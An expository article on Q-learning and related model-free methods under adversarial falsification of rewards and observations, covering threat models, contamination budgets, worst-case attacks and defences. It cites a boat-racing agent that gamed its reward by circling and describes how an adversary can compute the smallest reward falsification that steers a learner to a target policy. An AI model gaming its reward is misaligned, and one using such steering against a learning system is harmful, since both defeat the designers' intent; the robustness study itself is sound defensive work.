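# Model-free reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes when an adversary falsifies rewards and observations

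## Learning to control a Markov decision process without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the system, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the system moves to a new state. Over many steps the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, vehicles and power systems, and AI developers now use it to fine-tune large language models. The agent learns only from the rewards it receives and the states it observes, so an adversary who can falsify either has a way to change what the agent does.

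A model-based learner first estimates where each action leads and what reward it brings, then computes good behaviour from that estimate. A model-free learner learns values or behaviour directly from experience. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods need fewer samples in the worst case, but must store a number for every combination of state, action and next state, while model-free methods can store just one per state-action pair. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, consider model-free methods more practical and widely applicable, and give that as one reason to study their security.

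### States, rewards and values

The standard model of such a control problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

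The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps from now by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in a little under seven steps, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, this total is 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and appears in nearly every bound in the field.

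A policy π assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run. The value V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows π, so it can be used to compare actions in the same state.

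A machine with two states, Cool and Hot, illustrates these definitions. The agent can run it slow or fast, and γ = 0.9. In Cool, running slow gives a reward of 1 and keeps the machine Cool, while running fast gives a reward of 2 and makes it Hot. In Hot, running slow gives a reward of 0 and returns the machine to Cool, while running fast gives a reward of −10 and keeps it Hot.

Starting from Cool, always running slow earns 1 per step, which is worth 10. Running fast in Cool and slow in Hot earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.526. Always running fast earns 2 once and then −10 at every later step, which is worth 2 − 90 = −88. The alternating policy is the best of the three, but it is worth only about 5% more than always running slow.

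### The Bellman equation

Every finite MDP has at least one deterministic policy that is best from all states at once. Write V* and Q* for its value function and Q-function. Now suppose the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. It collects r(s, a), lands in some state s′, and from there can expect V*(s′), one step late. But V*(s′) is just the value of the best action available in s′. Hence

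Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The transitions of the machine are certain, so the sum over next states disappears and four equations remain:

- Q*(Cool, slow) = 1 + 0.9 V*(Cool)
- Q*(Cool, fast) = 2 + 0.9 V*(Hot)
- Q*(Hot, slow) = 0 + 0.9 V*(Cool)
- Q*(Hot, fast) = −10 + 0.9 V*(Hot)

If fast is best in Cool and slow is best in Hot, then V*(Cool) = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V*(Cool), which gives V*(Cool) = 2/0.19 = 10.526 and V*(Hot) = 0.9 × 10.526 = 9.474. Substituting these values into the four equations gives the results below, which agree with the assumption about which action is best in each state.

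| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* | Action gap in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | fast | 2 | Hot | 10.526 | 0.053 |
| Cool | slow | 1 | Cool | 10.474 | |
| Hot | slow | 0 | Cool | 9.474 | 10.95 |
| Hot | fast | −10 | Hot | −1.474 | |

The last column gives the action gap, which is the difference in Q* between the best action in a state and either the next best action or some named alternative. The gap is large in Hot. It is small in Cool because the extra reward of 1 from choosing fast is almost offset by the discounted loss from being in Hot rather than Cool a step later, 0.9 × (10.526 − 9.474) = 0.947.

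Solving by guesswork would not get far with a thousand states. What makes the equation tractable is a property of its right-hand side. Let T, the Bellman operator, be the map that takes any table of Q-values, right or wrong, and replaces each entry by the reward plus the discounted best value at the next state. Q* is the table that T leaves unchanged, its fixed point. Measure the distance between two tables by their largest difference in any entry, written ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. When T acts on both, the rewards cancel, and the difference at (s, a) is

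γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [max_a′ Q₁(s′, a′) − max_a′ Q₂(s′, a′)].

Two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the entries behind them, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

T is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was. T can have only one fixed point, because the distance d between two fixed points would satisfy d ≤ γd and so must be zero. From any starting table, k applications of T leave an error relative to Q* of at most γ^k times the initial error. Applying T repeatedly is called value iteration, the basic method for a known MDP.

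If the machine's table starts with all zeros, the first sweep gives a value of 2 for fast and 1 for slow in Cool. The second sweep puts slow ahead, 2.8 to 2, because the value of Hot does not yet include the rewards that follow a return to Cool. After the third sweep fast leads by 3.62 to 3.52, and it stays ahead from then on. Fast is the right choice in Cool, so three sweeps are enough to find it, although the values are still nearly 7 too low.

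### Q-learning

A model-free learner cannot apply T, because T averages over next states with probabilities that the learner does not know. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the average by whatever happened. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and observing s′, the agent updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

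The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the agent takes two steps on the machine, with all entries initially zero and α = 0.5. It starts in Cool and runs fast, receiving 2 and moving to Hot. Every entry for Hot is still zero, so the target is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 and Q(Cool, fast) moves from 0 to 1. Next it runs slow, receiving 0 and returning to Cool. The best entry there is now 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Q(Hot, slow) moves from 0 to 0.45. The agent has never received a positive reward in Hot, so the 0.45 comes entirely from the reward it received in Cool one step earlier. Any reward, true or false, spreads through the table in the same way.

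*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives the usual argument for why these partial updates converge to Q*. Each update is one exact step of T, scaled by α, plus noise that averages to zero. If the agent updated all entries together, the exact part would multiply the error by at most 1 − α(1 − γ) each time. The product of these factors tends to zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity; otherwise learning stalls before reaching Q*. The noise enters with variance proportional to α², so the squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, or the estimates never stop fluctuating. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements, but a constant step fails the second.

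Ding (2026) states the classical theorem in *Reinforcement Learning*. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 if the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often and the step sizes at each pair have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The second condition implies the first because, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out, the step sizes at a pair can have an infinite sum only if the agent visits it infinitely often.

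In practice, the visiting condition is the one that fails. If an agent on the machine always takes the action with the higher current entry and tries slow first in Cool, that entry rises above zero while the entry for fast stays at zero. The agent then runs slow forever, which has a value of only 10, and never reaches Hot. The common remedy is to take a random action with some small probability at each step, but this can fail too. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* describes how, once the system enters a group of states it cannot leave, the agent visits state-action pairs outside the group only finitely often, however randomly it acts.

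*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published convergence results in the field that had gaps or were wrong, and gives the first convergence proof for Q-learning that a computer has checked in full, in the proof language Lean. The proof assumes that the agent gathers data with one fixed policy, under which every state–action pair is reachable from every other and visits do not follow a rigid cycle. It also assumes that the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 is an artefact of the proof technique. The fixed policy is a more serious restriction, since most agents change how they explore as they learn.

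Rewards may also be random. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, write the update for rewards that vary around a mean. Because Q-learning averages the rewards it receives, it then converges to the Q* for the mean rewards.

The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, and the speed depends heavily on the step sizes. In the simplest case, with one state, one action, a fixed reward and γ = 0.9, steps of 1/t multiply the error by 1 − 0.1/t at update t, so cutting the initial error to a tenth takes about five billion updates. With steps of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), the fraction of the initial error left after T updates is exactly 10/(10 + T), so 90 updates suffice. Both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the known guarantees for each choice. The bound for 1/t steps includes a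 factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10^301 at γ = 0.999.

With well-chosen steps the picture is much better. Chen and colleagues analyse the synchronous version of Q-learning, in which a simulator supplies one fresh sample for every state–action pair at each iteration. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest error in the table after T iterations is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

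1/((1 − γ)² √T).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, and doubling the effective horizon at the same accuracy takes sixteen times as much. An agent that learns from a single run of experience also needs more data if the run covers the state–action pairs unevenly. In the sample count, 1/μ replaces the number of pairs, where μ is the share of time the run spends at its least-visited pair. The agent also needs extra samples at the start, until the starting point no longer affects how often the run visits each pair. On the machine, an agent that picks slow or fast by a fair coin visits each of the four pairs a quarter of the time, so 1/μ is 4. If it picks fast only one time in ten, it is in Hot a tenth of the time and runs fast there a tenth of that, so 1/μ rises to 100.

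The dependence on the horizon comes from Q-learning itself, not from a loose analysis. Li and colleagues constructed an MDP with four states and two actions on which the algorithm needs on the order of 1/(1 − γ)⁴ iterations for a given accuracy, while model-based methods need only 1/(1 − γ)³. The usual explanation is that the maximum in the target overestimates values. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and their independent estimates are each off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Q-learning feeds this overestimate back into the table at every step, and it is worst where actions are close in value, as they are in Cool.

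### Other model-free methods

When the task is only to evaluate a fixed policy, temporal-difference (TD) learning can do so with the update V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]. The bracketed term, the temporal difference, is the gap between the old estimate and a one-step look ahead. The update takes no maximum, so it introduces no optimism, and Chen and colleagues show that TD learning attains the better 1/(1 − γ)³ scaling. Huang and Zhu treat a more general form, TD(λ), which also uses each temporal difference to update states visited earlier, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ per step. If there are too many states for a table, the learner can describe each state by a few numerical features and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. TD learning still converges if the features are not redundant and the states are sampled as often as the policy visits them. It converges to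 the solution of a set of linear equations, which in general only approximates the true values. Zhang's computer-checked proof also covers this case.

Policy-gradient methods write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, instead of deriving it from a table of values. They change θ in the direction that raises the expected return J. The policy-gradient theorem, in Ding's notation, gives this direction as the average of ∇ log π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a) over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. Actions become more probable in proportion to how well they turn out. The oldest implementation, REINFORCE, replaces Q^π with the return observed on a single run, which is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting V^π(s) reduces the noise without changing the average direction, and leaves the advantage Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). For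 the optimal policy on the machine, the advantage is −0.053 for slow in Cool and −10.95 for fast in Hot, which are the action gaps with a minus sign. Actor-critic methods use TD learning to estimate V^π (the critic) while they learn the policy (the actor). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method of this kind, limits how far a single update can move the policy. All of these methods still compute the update direction from observed rewards.

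Deep Q-learning uses the same target as Q-learning but represents the Q-function with a neural network, which takes a state, such as a camera image, and returns a value for each action. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). In practice, a replay buffer and a target network keep training stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions and supplies random samples of them. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the main network that computes the Q(s′, a′) values in the target.

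The convergence proof does not carry over to a network. It needs each update to change only one entry, so that the contraction of T governs the whole table. A network shares its parameters among all states, so an update at one state shifts the values of others. This can cause divergence even with a single parameter w and two states, Left and Right, each with one action and no rewards, so that every true value is 0. Left leads to Right, and Right leads to itself. The approximator estimates the value of Left as w and the value of Right as 2w, which is exactly correct at w = 0. For w > 0 and γ = 0.9, applying T turns the estimates (w, 2w) into (1.8w, 1.8w), and the largest error falls from 2w to 1.8w. But the approximator cannot represent two equal nonzero values. Its best least-squares fit is (1.08w, 2.16w), so the largest error is now bigger than at the start. Each round of fitting multiplies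 w by 1.08, so the estimates grow without bound. A target network changes only the pace of this growth, because refitting against a frozen copy is the same calculation.

TD learning with linear features avoids the problem in this example because the system, left to run on its own, would spend nearly all its time in Right, where the updates shrink w. Q-learning lacks this protection because it learns about the best policy from data collected by another policy or an older version of the agent. Deep Q-learning has often worked well on particular tasks, but the guarantees for tabular methods do not extend to it.

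### How value errors become bad actions

An agent does not act on values as such. It acts greedily, taking in each state the action with the highest entry, and an error in the table matters only if it changes that choice. Suppose every entry is within e of Q*. For the agent to prefer an inferior action b to the best action a, the estimate for b must be at least as high as the estimate for a. The estimate for b is at most Q*(s, b) + e and the estimate for a is at least Q*(s, a) − e, so this requires

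Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) ≤ 2e.

An error of e can change the choice only where the action gap is at most 2e. On the machine, any table accurate to better than 0.026 gives the right action in every state, and any table accurate to better than 5.47 gives the right action in Hot. The second threshold is 208 times the first, so if the machine's rewards were noisy, learning at the 1/√T rate would need about 43,000 times as much data to settle the choice in Cool as in Hot.

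The condition is necessary for a mistake but not sufficient. Value iteration started from zeros makes the right choice in Cool after three sweeps, although the contraction bound 10.526 × 0.9^k doesn't drop below 0.026 until sweep 57. The early tables are wrong by nearly the same amount in every entry, and a shared error cancels when the agent compares two actions, so only a difference between the errors on those actions can change its choice.

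How much does a flipped choice cost? Let π be the greedy policy for a table with error e, and let D be the largest loss V*(s) − V^π(s) over all states. In any state, the action that π picks is at most 2e worse than the best one, if the agent were to behave optimally afterwards. It does not, because it keeps following π, and from the next state on it can lose up to D more, discounted by γ. So D ≤ 2e + γD, which rearranges to

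D ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

The small loss at each step accumulates over the effective horizon, so the total loss can reach 20 times the error in the table at γ = 0.9 and 200 times at γ = 0.99.

The bound is tight, because the machine attains it. An error of 0.0263 in each entry, downwards for fast and upwards for slow, is just enough to produce a tie in Cool, and an agent that breaks the tie towards slow runs slow forever. It earns 10 instead of 10.526, and the loss of 0.526 equals 2 × 0.0263/0.1. Producing a tie in Hot takes an error of 5.47. An agent that breaks that tie the wrong way stays in Hot at −10 per step, worth −100 instead of 9.474, and the loss of 109.47 again equals the bound. The choice that is easiest to corrupt is therefore also the one where corruption loses the least reward, at least while a single wrong action is the only damage and the table's errors stay within e.

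## Specifying what the adversary can change

The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) on the lost return holds whatever caused the error e. The size of the error an adversary can cause depends on the threat model, which specifies the signals the adversary can falsify, when and by how much it can falsify them, what it knows, and what it wants. A guarantee proved for one threat model can be useless under another.

### Which signal, and when

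*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges that an adversary can intercept. The adversary can change the system's state, show the agent a false observation, replace the agent's action before it reaches the system, or change the reward before it reaches the agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents that use neural networks, adds the policy itself as a target. Falsifying rewards or observations alters only what the agent is told, whereas changing the state or action alters what happens in the system.

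Reward tampering does harm only while the agent is learning, because an agent with a fixed policy does not use its rewards. A false state can do harm during both learning and use. During learning, the reported next state enters the Q-learning target. If the adversary always reports Cool instead of Hot after the agent runs fast in Cool, the agent learns to value running fast at 20, as if it yielded a reward of 2 at every step. During use, the agent selects its action based on the state it observes. An agent that follows the optimal policy but always observes Cool runs fast at every step, and its return from Cool falls from 10.526 to −88. An agent that continues to learn after deployment is vulnerable to both kinds of harm.

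A single attack can falsify both the observation and the reward. Huang and Zhu give the example of a vehicle that computes its reward from its GPS-measured distance to a destination. An adversary who spoofs the GPS signal falsifies both the measured position and the reward. They also mention cruder methods, such as pointing a laser at a camera or putting dirt on its lens. They distinguish altering a signal from blocking it.

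### How much

The simplest budget is a per-step bound Δ, which keeps every reward the agent receives within Δ of the true reward. It suits a drifting sensor or an attacker who must stay below an alarm threshold. Other budgets limit how often the adversary interferes but not the size of each change.

Under Huber contamination, which Maity and Mitra (2025) describe in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* as the toss of a biased coin, the learner receives a true reward with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, which must be below 1/2, it receives any value the adversary chooses, and the adversary can base that choice on everything that has happened so far. A small ε does not protect a learner that averages its rewards. If the adversary replaces 1% of the rewards for running slow in Cool with 101, their mean rises from 1 to 2. Ordinary Q-learning then converges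 to the Q* for the altered means, and Maity and Mitra proved in earlier work that this can be arbitrarily far from the true Q*, even when ε is small.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, apply the same model to the reported next state, with a separate probability of replacement. They name sensing errors and logging failures among the causes. A database that garbles a random 1% of its records would fit the model well. The learner always sees the current state correctly, even if the previous record reported it falsely. On one continuous run, the learner could detect a false report by comparing each reported next state with the current state in the following record, so the threat is most realistic where transitions are stored as separate records.

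Under strong contamination, the adversary chooses which samples to corrupt. For Q-learning, Maity and Mitra assume an adversary that knows the whole MDP, sees everything the learner observes, and can corrupt the rewards in at most a fraction ε of the first t iterations, for every t. By contrast, Huber's model fixes only the average number of corrupted samples, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.01, a Huber adversary corrupts 10 samples on average, but more than 10 about 42% of the time.

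Strong contamination is nevertheless the harder model for the learner. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) gives two reasons: the adversary sees the samples before acting, and it can remove true samples as well as add false ones. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 1. With ε = 0.01, a strong adversary can replace nearly every reward of 100 with 0 and make the action look worthless. A Huber adversary would corrupt only 1% of those rewards. But it can make an action whose reward is always 0 look exactly like this one, so under either model a learner that sees such rewards cannot tell whether the action's mean reward is 1 or 0.

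Seeing the data first may be the smaller of the two advantages. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for independent samples, Huber's model is equivalent to a variant in which the adversary sees the true samples before adding false ones.

When the agent learns from a single run of experience, an adversary that can choose when to corrupt rewards has a large advantage. Suppose the agent running the machine picks fast one time in ten, and so runs fast in Hot at only 1% of its steps. With ε = 0.01, a strong adversary can use its whole budget on those steps and replace nearly every reward the agent sees for running fast in Hot. No method of averaging can then recover the value, because almost no true data is left. A Huber adversary replaces only 1% of those rewards. Under Huber's model, Maity and Mitra proved a bound in which corruption does no extra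 harm at rarely visited state-action pairs, which they attribute to the adversary controlling what it injects but not when.

False user feedback can fit either model. Fake accounts that post ratings at random times resemble Huber contamination, while a group that waits for a particular product to appear before posting is closer to strong contamination.

The last budget is a total over the whole run. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) adds up a penalty for each deviation, and in one version the total is the number of false signals. This budget could model an intrusion that someone eventually discovers and stops. If the number of false rewards is finite, Q-learning still converges to Q*, provided the agent keeps visiting every state–action pair, because the convergence theorem holds from any starting table, including the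 one the learner has after the last false reward. The damage is the reward lost in the meantime, so work on this setting usually measures regret, the shortfall in total reward compared with the best policy.

### What the adversary knows and wants

Huang and Zhu rank adversaries by how much they know. An omniscient adversary knows the transition probabilities and the true reward of every state–action pair, while a peer knows only what the agent knows. An ignorant adversary sees only the reward signals, and a blind one sees nothing. These differences can disappear in a small system. For example, if a machine has four state–action pairs and gives a different reward for each, anyone who can read the reward also knows the state and the action.

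McMahan and colleagues express the adversary's aim as a reward function, g(s, a, r). If the adversary wants the agent's return to be low, g is −r. If it has a target policy, g is 1 when the agent's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. If it wants to bring about an unsafe state, g is 1 in that state. In the machine example, an adversary that wants less output would attack the agent's choice in Cool, and one that wants to do damage would attack the choice in Hot.

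### The adversary's own control problem

If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own MDP, in which that policy is part of the environment. In McMahan and colleagues' construction, the adversary's state is the true state together with whatever the agent and system have exchanged so far in the current step (the observation, then the action, then the reward). At each exchange, the adversary's available actions are the falsifications that its budget permits, for example all images that look similar to the true one. Each step has four exchanges, so the discount factor per exchange is γ^(1/4), which gives γ over a full step.

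Suppose an adversary may show the machine's agent either state at any time, and the agent follows the optimal policy. An adversary that minimizes only the next reward would show Hot whenever the machine is Cool, because slow gives a reward of 1 there and fast gives 2. The agent would then run slow forever and still get a return of 10. An adversary that solves the higher-level MDP instead shows Cool truthfully so that the machine heats up, then keeps showing Cool while it is Hot, which reduces the return to −88.

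The higher-level problem is an ordinary MDP, and if the rewards take finitely many values, its size is polynomial in the size of the original. An evaluator who knows the system can therefore compute the exact worst case for a given policy in polynomial time. An evaluator who does not know the system can train a second reinforcement learner as the adversary.

The construction requires a budget defined as a permitted set at each exchange. To handle a total budget over the run, the adversary's state would also have to include the remaining budget. If the agent were still learning, the state would have to include its whole table of values as well. McMahan and colleagues also count false rewards in the agent's return, so under reward tampering their worst case measures the reward the agent observes rather than the reward it earns.

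Finding a defence is harder than finding an attack, because the agent must commit to a policy and the adversary then chooses the best response to it. If the adversary can falsify observations, finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Even against a single known adversary, the agent still has to act without knowing the true state. If the agent sees the true state and the adversary only wants to lower the agent's return, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time.

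McMahan and colleagues tested their methods on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without interference, the optimal policy earns 3. An adversary that could act only in two regions near the other corners reduced this to −100 with false observations and to −160 with replaced actions. A policy computed for the worst case still earned 3 by passing between the two regions, but only because the agent knew where the adversary could act and had a way around.

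### Stealthy falsification

Under random replacement, repeated visits to the same pair give conflicting rewards, which can reveal the falsification. Huang and Zhu call falsification stealthy if the adversary avoids such conflicts by always altering the reward for the same transition in the same way. The false rewards then form an ordinary reward function. If running slow in Cool always appears to give a reward of 2, the agent has exactly the experience it would have on a machine where the reward really is 2.

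Q-learning therefore still converges, but to the Q* of the MDP with the falsified rewards. If no reward is off by more than Δ, this limit is within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true Q*, and whether the policy changes depends on the action gaps. More data does not correct the error, because every visit to a state-action pair yields the same false reward. "Stealthy" means only that the false rewards are consistent. An adversary that always reports a reward of a million meets the definition, even if a simple range check would expose it.

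### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Consistent corruption can also arise without an adversary. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) cite an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. They also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes.

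Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under that assumption, every policy has some environment in which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Let G be the true reward that the agent collects over t steps in the original world. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function undoes this change before applying the original corruption. The agent therefore observes the same rewards, behaves the same way and collects t − G. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The largest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These regrets add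 up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

Suppose the machine's rewards are mirrored within their range of −10 to 2, so that running fast earns 2 in Hot and −10 in Cool. If the adversary has no budget, an agent that observes the original rewards cannot rule out that the mirrored machine is the real one, where the best policy is to get hot and stay hot. The budgets described earlier exclude this possibility. The adversary would have to change some rewards by 12, which any smaller per-step bound forbids. It would also have to change every reward the agent sees, whereas under Huber contamination most rewards at each state-action pair are true.

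Everitt and colleagues rejected a per-step bound because in all their examples the observed reward is high and the true one is close to zero. They assume instead that at most q states are corrupt, by any amount, and that the designers may know some other states to be safe. Even under these assumptions, a standard agent suffers nearly the maximum regret in environments they constructed with at most two corrupt states. So does a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Both agents settle on the state that looks best and cannot find out whether it is corrupt.

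One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. An ordinary agent learns the reward only by being in the state, so it has no way to check whether the reward is inflated. With the richer data, it can recover the true reward of any state that it can assess from at least one safe state. It can also do so from more than 2q states, because at most q of the reports are wrong and the majority is therefore right. A human evaluator whom the agent consults back in the laboratory would meet the condition. Watching a person act often would not, because the person's actions are informative only about states within easy reach. The remedy assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on the state being assessed. If a supervisor misjudged a particular state no matter where the agent asked about it, the majority would be wrong.

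The other remedy, quantilising, needs no extra data. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With the best choice of δ, its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. The bound requires that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that good states are plentiful: for every δ, at most a share δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. Merely taking random actions now and then gives no such protection, because most of the available actions may lead to the corrupt state.

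In a grid with 25 states, Everitt and colleagues placed one corrupt cell, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one or more goal cells with a reward of 0.9. Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92, but its average true reward was about 0.009. With four goal cells and the δ of 0.8 that the theory recommends, the quantilising agent's average true reward was 0.77. With a single goal cell it was only 0.05, so the assumption that good states are plentiful matters in practice.

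The guarantee a designer can hope for depends on which of these threats is the real one.

| Threat | Resembles | Guarantee it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent change to rewards during learning, each at most Δ | Miscalibrated or mildly spoofed sensor | Q-learning converges to within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q* (Huang and Zhu) |
| Rewards replaced with probability ε (Huber) | Fake ratings at random moments | With robust averaging, an error of order √ε/(1 − γ), however large the false rewards (Maity and Mitra) |
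| Reported next states replaced with probability ε (Huber) | Logging errors | With robust averaging, an error of order ε/(1 − γ)² (Maity and Mitra) |
| A share ε of rewards, chosen by the adversary (strong) | Coordinated fake users | An error of order √ε if a simulator samples every pair at each iteration (Maity and Mitra); on a single run, rarely visited pairs may have no true data left |
| Finitely many false rewards over the run | Intrusion that someone stops | Convergence to Q* if visits to every pair continue; reward lost in the meantime |
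| Rewards wrong by any amount in at most q states | Software bug, loophole in a scoring rule | True rewards recoverable with a safe observer or more than 2q observers; otherwise limited regret from quantilising, if good states are plentiful (Everitt and colleagues) |
| Any consistent corruption of rewards | Unknown fault | None: regret can reach at least half the maximum (Everitt and colleagues) |
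| False observations during use, within a permitted set | Blinded camera, spoofed position | Exact worst case of a fixed policy in polynomial time; finding the best defence is NP-hard (McMahan and colleagues) |

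## Estimating how far falsified rewards can move the learned policy

If an adversary can change each reward by at most Δ, a designer can estimate before training which behaviours the adversary could teach the agent. The estimate requires Δ, the discount factor γ, and the action gaps. The designer can compute the gaps from a model of the system or estimate them from a trusted run. This method does not work against an adversary that replaces a few rewards with arbitrary values, because the changes then have no finite bound Δ.

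### Consistent falsification

Suppose first that the falsification is consistent, so that the agent always sees r̃(s, a) in place of r(s, a). Q-learning then converges to Q̃*, the optimal Q-function for the false rewards. Huang and Zhu prove this using the contraction property. The Bellman operator for the false rewards, T̃, differs from T only in the reward term, so it contracts by the same factor γ. The noise in the updates still averages to zero because the adversary does not change the next states.

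The distance between the two limits follows from the fact that both are fixed points, which gives Q̃* − Q* = T̃Q̃* − TQ*. At any state–action pair, the two rewards differ by at most Δ, and the discounted best next values differ by at most γ‖Q̃* − Q*‖. So

‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ Δ + γ ‖Q̃* − Q*‖, and therefore ‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ Δ/(1 − γ).

If an adversary changes each reward by at most Δ, each action value can move by at most Δ/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 in the rewards can therefore move a value by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99. Adding Δ to every reward moves every value by this maximum, but it does not change the policy because the equal increases cancel when the agent compares actions.

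Huang and Zhu prove a matching bound for policy evaluation by TD(λ) with linear features. The falsification shifts the learned values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times its own size, where both are measured by a root mean square over the states, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each. The bound does not depend on λ, so tuning λ gives the designer no guaranteed protection against falsification. The choice of λ matters only for the error that the features cause without an adversary. At γ = 0.9, that error is guaranteed to be at most 2.3 times the smallest error the features allow if λ = 0, and exactly the smallest error if λ = 1.

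One example is a random walk over 20 states in a row, with costs that rise from 1 at the ends to 10 in the middle. The learner fits a quadratic curve to the values. When the adversary changed the cost at the last state from 1 to 20, the fitted values became inaccurate at distant states too, because the curve has only three coefficients for all 20 states. A change of 19 at one state in twenty has a weighted size of 19/√20 = 4.2, so the bound allows the values to shift by up to 42, compared with a true average of 55.

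### When a small shift changes the policy

Huang and Zhu also show that an arbitrarily small shift in the values can change a policy. For example, suppose two policies disagree in every state, and two copies of a value table have 1 in every entry. One copy is changed by slightly raising the entries for the first policy's actions, and the other by slightly raising those for the second policy's actions. The two tables are still almost identical, but an agent that acts greedily on one will choose a different action in every state from an agent that acts greedily on the other.

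A task's robustness depends on the distance from its Q* to the nearest table that produces the target policy. The smallest change that closes an action gap moves each of the two entries by half the gap, so this distance is half the largest gap that the adversary has to close. Consistent falsification moves the entries by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so the adversary fails if Δ is below (1 − γ) times this distance. Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the set of reward functions within this bound of the true one.

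Outside the robust region the adversary may still fail, and for consistent falsification Huang and Zhu give the exact condition. Let Ṽ be the value of the target policy under the false rewards. The agent learns the target policy if and only if, for every state s and every action a other than the target action,

r̃(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′) < Ṽ(s).

This condition means that, under the false rewards, departing once from the target policy is never better than following it. Ṽ is linear in the false rewards, so an adversary who knows the transition probabilities can use standard software to find the smallest falsification that meets the condition.

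Suppose the adversary wants the agent to run the machine slow in Cool. Two slow steps earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while a fast step and then a slow one earn 2, and both sequences end in Cool. If the adversary raises the reward for slow in Cool by x and lowers the rewards for fast in Cool and slow in Hot by x, the first total rises by 1.9x and the second falls by 1.9x. To reverse the difference of 0.1, 3.8x must exceed 0.1, so any x above about 0.026 is enough.

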